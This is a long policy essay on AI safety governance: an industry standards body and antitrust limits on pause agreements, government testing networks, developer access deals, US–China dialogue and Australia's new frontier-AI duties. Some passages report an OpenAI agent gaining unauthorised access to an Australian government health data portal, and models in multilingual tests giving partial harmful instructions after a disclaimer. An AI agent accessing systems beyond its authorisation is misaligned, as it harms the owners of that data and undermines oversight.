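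Supporters of open models, some of whom have their own coalition in the AI Alliance, have a further reason for concern, because the same rule could be feasible for closed models and nearly impossible for open ones. Hassabis, for example, wanted frontier developers to work with the standards body to fix serious weaknesses found after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are published. 李 reports fears that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers would struggle to take part in setting its standards.

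Some of the proposal's terms address these criticisms. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, so a company with $200 million in revenue would pay nothing unless it trained a frontier model. He also wanted open-source representatives on the board. Under the reported SAFA plan, the first assessments would apply to the founders and spare many of their competitors, which makes it less likely that the plan aims to burden those competitors.

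The exemption doesn't fully answer Gomez, though. If a developer stays outside in the first years, its competitors may have already written the tests by the time its model crosses the threshold. The founders also control the threshold, at least until they appoint an independent board. A growing company would face the whole compliance cost just as it became a serious rival.

Closed developers also have a safety argument for including open models in the rules. If an open model can help someone make a biological weapon as much as a closed one can, exempting it would weaken the rules. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure. If he is right, restricting open models would be harmful as well as burdensome. The disagreement is partly about facts, since broad access helps both defenders find weaknesses and attackers exploit them, and its overall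 effect may vary with the danger.

Unlike a small developer, Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when many companies train and run models. Its opposition to the standards body may therefore reflect an interest in having many customers. Hess reports that Nvidia and other technology companies also opposed a ban on Chinese open models that the White House was considering. Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't disprove Huang's arguments about safety, just as the founders' interest in burdening rivals doesn't disprove theirs.

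SAFA's detailed rules would be better evidence of the founders' aims. A founder concerned mainly with safety should accept fees that rise with revenue, free testing for small developers and a board on which its own employees cannot outvote the other members. Requirements that match the founders' existing paperwork but add little protection would support the charge of entrenchment.

### What antitrust law allows

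Even a joint safety body set up in good faith must comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts judge such agreements in two ways. Under the per se rule, they usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

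Safety is a difficult defence to use under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. A developer would therefore have a stronger defence arguing that shared tests help customers compare products than arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

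An agreement to pause development raises the greatest difficulty because it limits what competitors produce. Felstead examines four ways to organise a pause, taken from Alaga and Schuett's paper *Coordinated pausing* (2023).

| Arrangement | What developers do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
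| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, and promises to pause if its own or another developer's model fails | Still present, but an independent auditor and objective tests give the developers an argument for the rule of reason |
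| Legal requirement | They pause because the law orders them to | None |

This is why the loss of federal involvement matters for SAFA. Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown. If a law required developers to slow down when the body told them to, they could comply without breaking antitrust law. But three competitors that agreed to slow down through a private organisation might be making the kind of agreement that courts condemn most readily. Encouragement from the White House would not protect them as a legal requirement would.

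A less obvious example is OpenAI's promise, in its founding charter, to stop competing with and start assisting another project that comes close to building AGI, if that project is sufficiently safe and shares OpenAI's values. OpenAI could stop competing on its own without breaking section 1. But it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it, and Felstead thinks the resulting agreement could count as a restriction of output. Two developers that agreed to keep the price of their safest models high would risk automatic condemnation, even if they did so to pay for more safety research.

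Exchanging information usually carries less legal risk, because it isn't in itself an agreement to restrict output, fix prices or divide markets. But it can still create legal risk if it makes such an agreement easier or reduces the parties' incentive to compete. A warning about a new jailbreak reveals little about a company's commercial plans, while sharing future prices, launch dates or the capabilities of unreleased models reveals much more. Pacing depends on knowing about unreleased models, so the legal risk is another reason to rely on an outside evaluator that publishes limited findings.

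The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as amended in 2004, already offers some legal protection by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to the standards-setting work of standards development organisations. Felstead suggests that a mutual auditor might qualify. However, the Act's definition of such an organisation excludes the companies that take part in it, and requires open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body that three developers ran for themselves would struggle to meet these requirements. Giving Cohere and open-model developers a real say would improve its chances, which could reduce the founders' legal risk as well as partly answer Gomez's complaint.

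Whether developers need a new waiver depends on what they want to do. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum has shared information among its members since then, without a special exemption. This suggests that existing law allows a good deal of safety work, but the absence of a lawsuit doesn't prove that the work is free of legal risk. Felstead argues that even exaggerated fears of antitrust action can discourage useful cooperation. Anthropic made a similar point in 2024, when it asked regulators for guidance on what the law permits.

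Official guidance would help but could not give complete protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024. New guidelines would show developers how the two agencies intended to act, but state attorneys general and private companies could still sue. Felstead therefore also considers new legislation modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research.

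The case for a waiver is strongest for a coordinated pause, because the legal risk is greatest there and a developer that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Congress could limit the waiver to pauses that follow a failed safety test, require an independent auditor to confirm the failure, and set an end date for the pause. It could also keep agreements on prices and customers illegal. Developers that wanted only to slow down for safety would have little reason to object to these limits, and a request for a much broader waiver would strengthen Ferguson's suspicion.

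## Why governments join

A government can ban the sale of a model or order a company to test it, and no industry forum can do either. Yet many governments have joined voluntary bodies with other governments or signed voluntary testing agreements with developers. Some may want to share the cost of finding out what AI models can do. Others may be siding with one power against another, or trading something they have for access to models that only developers hold. A government can have all of these motives at once, but each would lead it to choose different partners.

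### Sharing the cost of knowledge

A good test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid is expensive to build, but other governments can then use it almost for free. Economists call this a collective good. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) defines a good as collective if it isn't feasible to exclude those who didn't pay, if one more member can enjoy it at little or no extra cost, or both. The paper's main example is NATO's military strength, but Olson and Zeckhauser meant the theory to cover any organisation that independent nations set up to further their common interests.

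Suppose a suite of safety tests costs 10 to build. It is worth 15 to a large state with many AI companies and 6 to a small state.

| Who pays | Large state's net gain | Small state's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The large state alone | 5 | 6 |
| The small state alone | 15 | −4 |
| Each pays half | 10 | 1 |

The large state will build the suite even without help because it gains 5, while the small state never will because it would lose 4. The small state knows this, so it free rides, paying nothing and ending up slightly better off than the large state. The large state could threaten to build nothing unless the small state pays half the cost, but the small state has little reason to believe the threat, since the large state would give up its gain of 5 by carrying it out.

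The theory also predicts that allies will build too little. Suppose a second suite, for testing models in more languages, would also cost 10 and be worth 8 to the large state and 5 to the small one. It would be worth 13 to them together, but neither would pay for it alone. They would need to agree that the small state would contribute at least 2, and a joint body gives them a place to negotiate that.

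Olson and Zeckhauser compared the 14 NATO members for which they had figures in 1964. The United States had the largest economy and spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent 1.7%. Among the members in between, the share spent on defence was only loosely related to the size of the economy. Portugal, which was fighting wars in its African colonies, had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, at 7.7%. The correlation between the rankings by economic size and by defence share is about 0.49, so size explained only part of the difference in spending.

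They also noted that in an all-out war, or when countries feel exceptionally insecure, each may keep up its own effort however much its allies do. Britain, for example, did not cut its war effort between 1941 and 1944, even as American mobilisation made its side stronger. If governments became frightened enough of AI, they would probably free ride less too.

### The network of government institutes

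The closest equivalent to such an alliance in AI safety is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate, and launched the network that November. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) listed four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared approaches to interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The first three are collective goods of the kind Olson and Zeckhauser described, since anyone can use a published method for free.

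In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name that June. A government that dislikes regulation can more easily belong to a network devoted to measurement, which may partly explain the change.

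The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024. A larger exercise followed in February 2025. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, it covered two open-weight models and ten languages, and produced 6,000 translated prompts. It also used more than 130,000 prompts about cybersecurity and 40 tasks that required a model to carry out a multi-step cyber operation. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, models that use software tools to act on a user's behalf.

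The members learned most about the tests themselves. In the second exercise, people who knew the languages caught errors in the automated scoring. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on automated scores could therefore misjudge how safe a model was for many of its citizens.

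*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies every member's documented role in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore ran the multilingual tests in all ten languages on its own platform. Australia ran tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

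The burden was uneven, as the theory predicts, but it didn't fall on the largest members. Singapore, a city-state, did more of the documented work than Canada or Japan. Olson and Zeckhauser would reply that a "large" member is one that values the collective good highly, whatever its size. That defense works only if there is a way to measure how much Singapore values safety tests other than by what it spends on them.

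A better explanation may be that leading the work brings a reward that free riders don't share. Suppose the small state in the table would gain standing worth 5 by building the suite itself. Paying then leaves it with 6 + 5 − 10 = 1, so it will pay if the large state doesn't, and the large state will get its 15 without paying. There are now two Nash equilibria, one where only the large state pays and one where only the small state does. Britain openly seeks this kind of standing. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has presented the country as an "honest broker" on AI, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Singapore's motive is harder to establish, but the example shows how a small state could come to do work that benefits a much larger one.

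Members that ran no models also contributed knowledge that the lead institutes could not easily have bought elsewhere. Kenyan staff translated and annotated the Kiswahili material. For the third exercise they also built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other member outside the lead institutes contributed new tasks. Canada translated and analysed the Cantonese and Farsi tests.

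Adan and colleagues think such members may be getting too little in return. The lead institute controlled Kenya's tasks, the scoring rules were designed elsewhere, and the records don't show that Kenya could repeat the test by itself. The network may therefore spread test findings more widely than the ability to run tests. The documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada's position also makes it hard to explain the division of roles by national wealth alone. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of an exercise. This would make joint testing more expensive but leave more governments able to test for themselves.

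The network was still active in 2026 but had turned towards guidance. Members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on tasks such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists all ten founding members, including the United States, and names AI agents as the next priority. But Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint test after the one in July 2025. Guidance takes fewer resources to produce than a joint test and doesn't require anyone to share a model.

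In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as they can but withhold details such as datasets on biological weapons or techniques for bypassing safeguards. The theory of alliances is limited here because a government can withhold what it learns from testing an unreleased model, so the knowledge need not become a collective good. Governments mostly obtain such knowledge by dealing directly with developers.

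### Access in exchange for expertise and goodwill

Developers know far more about their models than governments do. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A government without its own frontier model has to ask a developer for access to examine one before public release.

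In return for access, governments can offer developers expertise on weapons and cyber attacks, some of it secret. A developer may also want goodwill from officials who can restrict its sales. If this exchange is why the two sides work together, governments with the most expertise or power over developers should get the best access, and others should get little, even if they offer to share the cost of testing.

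Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and the institute shared the results with its American counterpart. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US institute access to new models before and after release. The companies would also receive feedback on how to make their models safer. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* quotes the companies' public reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called third-party testing an important part of AI development. Sam Altman said that testing should happen at the national level and that the "US needs to continue to lead", which is a reason to favour one's own government over an international body.

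In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with the US institute, which had by then become CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI listed voluntary product improvements among the benefits. It also wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition", which has more to do with rivalry than safety.

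Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the British institute. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said testing would show whether the company's systems worked as intended and help it stay ahead of criminal misuse, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A company with many government and business customers has an interest in learning about flaws early, and specialists from two governments may find different ones.

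It is hard to say how freely the developers signed. A day before the May announcement, reports emerged that the administration was considering compulsory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A developer that expects an order can gain by volunteering first. But companies had been agreeing to tests since 2024, when no such order seemed close, so that threat can't be the whole explanation.

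The US centre was not a very secure partner either. No law gave it permanent standing, although some members of Congress had proposed one. Its director, Chris Fall, had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who lasted four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A testing centre needs people who understand frontier models, but many of them have worked for the companies it tests.

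Britain's access to American developers depended on the White House. Suppose a British test gives a developer advice worth 4 and takes staff time worth 1. The developer gains 3 and should agree. But if the White House objects and would do the developer harm worth 10, agreeing leaves the developer 7 worse off. Britain can therefore lose access without having done anything to offend the developer.

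In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that one official defended the request by saying that the developers were "American companies". Anthropic did not give Britain its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

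The interruption was only partial. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request that developers not share models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that pre-release testing would continue. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the access would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

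The episode is strong evidence for the exchange account. Britain ran the best-funded institute and coordinated the international network, but neither gave it a right to see a model. The episode also helps explain why the network's second exercise used open-weight models, which members could test without permission from a developer or the US government.

American testing has become harder for outsiders to follow. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A developer that suspects the findings will serve a political purpose may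 hesitate to hand over a model without safeguards, but it may also hesitate to refuse.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

International relations scholars have a different explanation for why states form groups. States balance when they join others to resist the strongest or most threatening state, and bandwagon when they side with it. In *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, Walt (1988) used the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan to argue that states mostly balance, and that they respond to threat rather than to power alone. How threatening a state is depends on its power, how close it is, its ability to attack, and what others believe it intends.

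In the early Cold War, Western Europe sided with the United States because the Soviet Union was closer and seemed more aggressive. The United States was the stronger power, producing about 40% of the world's output in 1950 compared with the Soviet Union's 13.5%. If states simply opposed the strongest country, Western Europe would have sided with Moscow.

AI presents a similar puzzle. By Segal's figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of the chips used for AI, and China had about 15%. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a grouping meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain were among the countries that signed its declaration at the launch, and India signed in February 2026. A theory based only on power would instead predict a broad coalition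 against the United States.

These governments may be balancing against China, which is near several of them and has territorial disputes with Japan and India. They could also be bandwagoning with the United States, which has most of the chips. Governments would sign the same agreements for either reason while the United States seems friendly, so the two motives are easier to distinguish when it doesn't. Allies that side with Washington because they fear Beijing more should start to drift away as Washington becomes more threatening to them, while bandwagoners should stay as long as it remains strong.

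In January 2026, Walt wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that nobody should be surprised by how the world was reacting to Trump's threats. In June the administration cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, and in September it delayed Britain's access. Britain lobbied Washington rather than turning to a rival. Segal observes that middle powers such as the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea hope to become less dependent on both Washington and Beijing by building strength in some part of the AI supply chain. But he doubts they can catch up if frontier models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, so states that resent their supplier may still have no alternative.

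Pax Silica, which is not mainly a safety body, offers benefits that its members can withhold from outsiders, such as secure supplies and investment. This gives governments a reason to pick a side. Anyone can use a published method for testing Kiswahili prompts, so governments can't use it to reward loyalty in the same way. Balancing should therefore be clearer in arrangements over chips than in those over safety tests.

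In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. China has never belonged to the network of government institutes, so the proposal would give it a joint body that it could shape. Balancing against the United States explains why Beijing would want one. It explains less well why other governments would join, since a poorer country may want training, computing power or cheap models without fearing the United States. The proposal was also open to governments that worked with Washington, so joining would not show which side a government was on. A demand that members give up American chips or testing agreements would be much better evidence of balancing.

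The Paris AI summit of February 2025 fits badly with the theory that governments join coalitions to side with one of two rival camps. About 60 countries and organisations signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, but China signed, and so did most American allies, including Japan, Canada and Australia.

The United States and Britain, which refused to sign the declaration, also gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security. Its stated complaint was consistent with the work of its own institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute days later, though some suspected that Britain was following Washington. Neither country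 left a coalition by refusing. Both stayed in the international network, and they appear to have objected to what the declaration contained. The declaration was not binding, so signing it didn't prove loyalty to France or China either.

### Talks between the two main rivals

Balancing is least able to explain cooperation between the United States and China, the two states with the most reason to fear each other. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement included no limit on what either country could build.

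Washington's move to open a channel to its main rival came one day after Politico revealed that the White House was keeping new models from British testers, even though Britain is one of its closest allies. A theory that states help their friends and resist their enemies would predict the reverse.

A common danger better explains why governments join, because an AI accident in one country can harm another or look like an attack. Suppose officials find a foreign AI agent inside a hospital network and think there is a 50% chance that the other government sent it. They rate the harm from retaliating against an accident at 20 and the harm from ignoring a real attack at 30. The expected harm is 10 if they retaliate and 15 if they do nothing, so they retaliate. If the other government explains what happened through a shared channel and their estimate falls to 20%, the expected harm is 16 if they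 retaliate and only 6 if they do nothing. The channel has then prevented a conflict that neither side wanted, even if they remain rivals in everything else.

A government that had sent the agent on purpose would also call it an accident, so officials would need some way to check the explanation before believing it, perhaps by examining the developer's logs. A channel is most useful if the two sides agree before an emergency on what evidence they would exchange.

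The danger was already real by then. On 23 September, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its government's websites, and nobody suggested that Washington had ordered it to. That disclosure came too late to have prompted the talks announced two days later, but other companies and agencies had already reported similar incidents. The shared danger also explains why the agreement is modest. As in the models of mutual restraint described earlier, a promise to slow down would require each side to see how fast the other was moving. An incident channel requires much less trust, and each country benefits from using it even while they race.

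The talks have other possible explanations. The summit also dealt with tariffs, so the AI dialogue may have been part of a wider bargain. Each government may also hope to learn about the other's progress, or to look responsible without giving up much. That same week, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", which suggests he did not see the dialogue as a first step towards common rules. The best sign that danger was the motive would be a government using the channel after a real incident, especially to report an accident that embarrassed it.

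### When a state acts alone

Australia belonged to the network of institutes from the start and ran its own tests in two of the three joint exercises. Its membership and testing gave it no warning when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a government health data portal in June 2026. The public learned of the incident in late September. The Australian government later called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

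On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate binding duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the plan. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
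- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, all of which it accepted. They include considering compulsory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. They also include exploring legal protections for people who report incidents and near misses, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

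The duty to report incidents shows why a government might not wait for its partners. Prompt news of a breach in Australian systems is valuable mainly to Australia, so it can't expect another country to obtain that news for it. In October the new US task force on AI said that developers must report security incidents with their models, but a report to the US government would not by itself inform the Australian government. The theory of alliances predicts free riding when everyone shares the benefit of an action, but here Australia would receive most of the benefit and could obtain it with its own law.

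Independent evaluation is different because Australia could in principle rely on British or American tests. But Britain's experience in September showed that even a close American ally could temporarily lose access to models. Olson and Zeckhauser's exception for periods of unusual insecurity may also apply, since alarm over the breach could have made Australia willing to pay for its own protection whatever its partners did, although a single case can't establish this.

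A state that acts alone must also consider whether companies will comply. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a sequence of moves in which a government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies may leave the market. For example, if Australian customers are worth 8 to a developer, it will stay if compliance costs 3 but withdraw if compliance costs 10, and Australians will then lose the product.

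The announced duties are probably relatively light. The leading developers have already promised to publish safety frameworks, and the signatories of the White House accord agreed to independent assessment. A developer that keeps those promises would need to do little else besides report incidents quickly. Companies that have broken them would have to do more, because the law would turn the promises into obligations.

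The burden on companies could still grow during drafting. The government has not published a bill or a starting date, or defined a frontier company, a serious risk or a notifiable incident. It also hasn't decided how much access evaluators would get to confidential models. A parliamentary committee had recommended limiting how the authorities could use information that companies volunteer about an incident. The November announcement didn't include this protection, although the government accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar. Without it, a company that discovers a breach nobody else has noticed would have a reason not to report it.

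Australia has not left the international network, and the new law would give its institute more to do. A national law can require a company to open its models, while a joint body can help evaluators decide what to test and how to compare the results. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to guard their independence where it matters most to them and to cooperate where common rules bring real economic gains. They also describe how a large market such as the European Union can sometimes set standards worldwide, because it is cheaper for companies to sell one product everywhere. Australia's market is probably too small for that, but the country doesn't need to change how developers behave elsewhere to learn when one of their agents has broken into an Australian system.

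## Hedging through several memberships

Companies and governments often belong to several joint bodies at once. One reason may be hedging, which means keeping ties to rivals while it is unclear which body, or which great power, will end up setting the rules. If hedging explains the overlap, we would expect them to belong to rival bodies while the outcome is uncertain and leave the losing bodies once it is clear.

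### What counts as hedging

Farmers and investors hedge by making a second deal that will pay off if the first goes badly. Kuik and Rozman, in *Light or Heavy Hedging*, apply the idea to states caught between China and the United States. They expect states to hedge when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. They say a hedging state must avoid taking sides between the competing powers, adopt policies that counteract one another, and use those policies both to keep what it gains from each power and to prepare a fallback in case relations go wrong. A state might trade heavily with China, for example, while building defence ties with several other countries.

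States that balance or bandwagon pick a side, so they have fewer alternatives if they chose badly. A neutral state avoids picking a side, but it is hedging only if it also arranges some protection.

Hedging is hard to tell apart from indecision because both can produce contradictory policies. Kuik, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, calls the approach of Malaysia and Vietnam "low-profile but not indecisive". Yet he also thinks that hedging is often instinctive, and that a divided government can hedge without an overall plan. Official statements don't help much, since governments avoid the word so as not to signal distrust of the powers they want to keep friendly. It is better evidence of hedging if a government gives up money or goodwill for a fallback it may never use, because an undecided government would have no particular reason to do that.

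### Joining one body, both or neither

Suppose two bodies, A and B, compete to set an industry's rules and only one will survive. Joining either now costs 1. Anyone outside the winning body when the contest ends must then join it at a cost of 5.

| Choice | Expected cost if A and B are equally likely to win | Expected cost if A has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Join neither | 5 | 5 |
| Join A only | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
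| Join B only | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 |
| Join both | 2 | 2 |

Joining both bodies is cheapest when their chances are even, but joining A alone is cheaper once A is the clear favourite. Membership of B acts as insurance that costs 1 and saves 5 if A loses. If *p* is A's chance of winning, this insurance is worth buying when 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or when *p* is below 80%. If members pay again every year, they should let their membership of B lapse once *p* rises above 80%. The overlap in membership between rival bodies should therefore shrink as a winner emerges.

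The cost of membership affects how quickly this happens. If joining costs only 0.2, insurance is worthwhile until A's chance reaches 96%, so companies could keep cheap memberships long after most people think the contest is over.

The best choice also depends on the cost of switching late. If that cost is 1.5 instead of 5 and the chances are even, joining neither body costs 1.5, joining one costs an average of 1.75, and joining both costs 2. So an actor that belongs to neither body may have calculated that waiting costs the least.

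Waiting can also be a tactic. *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* (van Wegberg, 2003) models two committees that are each trying to choose a technical standard. Each committee has one company that owns a technology and one ally that doesn't mind whose technology wins. If both committees choose in the same round, the industry gets two incompatible standards, but if only one chooses, the other adopts its standard. The owner always proposes its own technology, while the ally sometimes holds out to see whether the other committee will settle first. Each company in the model belongs to only one committee, so the allies can't hedge by joining both. The result still suggests that companies are likely to hedge when they need a common standard but have no technology of their own to promote.

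A second membership may also anger a government's first partner. If that adds 2 to the table's total for joining both bodies, the total rises to 4, which is worse than the 3.5 for picking one at even odds. Governments therefore have another reason to hedge quietly, or to choose a second tie that their first partner will tolerate.

### Which bodies developers belong to

Leading AI developers belong to many of the same bodies. The table below covers twelve companies and three bodies: the Frontier Model Forum; the Coalition for Secure AI, which writes guidance and develops tools for building secure AI systems; and the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that maintains open protocols for AI agents. Each date shows when a membership list, announcement or news report last confirmed the company's membership. A company marked "Not confirmed" may still have joined.

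| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Coalition for Secure AI | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | December 2025 | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Google | December 2025 | February 2026 | December 2025 |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | February 2026 | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Meta | December 2025 | February 2026 | Not confirmed |
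| Nvidia | No | February 2026 | Not confirmed |
| IBM | No | February 2026 | February 2026, through its subsidiary Red Hat |
| Cohere | No | July 2024 | Not confirmed |
| xAI | No | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Alibaba | No | Not confirmed | August 2026 |
| Huawei | No | Not confirmed | February 2026 |

The Forum's dates come from its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), which lists one board member from each of six companies. The Forum's *Publications* page showed no announcement of a newer member by September 2026. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024) names the security coalition's founders, and SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* names several of its sponsors in February 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the Agentic AI Foundation's first members. A February announcement by the Agentic AI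 Foundation (2026) names Huawei, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) names Alibaba.

Developers also belong to three other bodies: the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023; the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded in 2016; and MLCommons, which runs benchmarks. The table leaves these bodies out because their founding member lists are too old to show who belongs now.

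### Hedging, different functions or cheap entry

Five developers appear in all three columns, but this is poor evidence of hedging, because the three bodies are not clearly rivals. The Frontier Model Forum described itself in 2024, when Amazon and Meta joined, as the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. The security coalition deals with AI systems of all kinds, and the Agentic AI Foundation looks after shared software, including a protocol contributed by Anthropic that connects AI models to outside tools. All three bodies could succeed, and a company has a use for each if it builds frontier models, sells them to security-conscious customers and wants its agents to work with other companies' software. If the five joined for these reasons, the overlap should last however well any one body does.

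Low prices probably explain much of the rest. In December 2025 the Agentic AI Foundation charged existing Linux Foundation members $350,000 for a platinum membership, which is 0.0007% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion. A company with fewer than 100 employees could join at the silver level for $5,000. The foundation had 146 members in February 2026, 247 in August and more than 300 by 22 October, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that the Chinese company Ant Group had joined. When hundreds of companies join at these prices, we can infer little about what any one of them expects to happen.

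The Forum has much stricter entry conditions and far fewer members, so easy entry can't explain why the same six companies belonged to it, though a shared interest in frontier models can.

Hedging also makes sense only if joining late is a serious disadvantage, and the evidence on this is mixed. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) admitted Meta as a premier sponsor, the same level as Google and Microsoft, about a year and a half after its launch, so waiting did not lower Meta's sponsorship level. But the Agentic AI Foundation limits platinum membership to eight companies, and eight had joined by its launch. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page, each gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board and influence over the budget and new projects. A latecomer can get one of these places only if a member gives it up. That is a reason to join early, but it is a reason to hedge only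 if a rival foundation might win instead. The foundation made such a contest less likely by bringing together protocols from several competitors.

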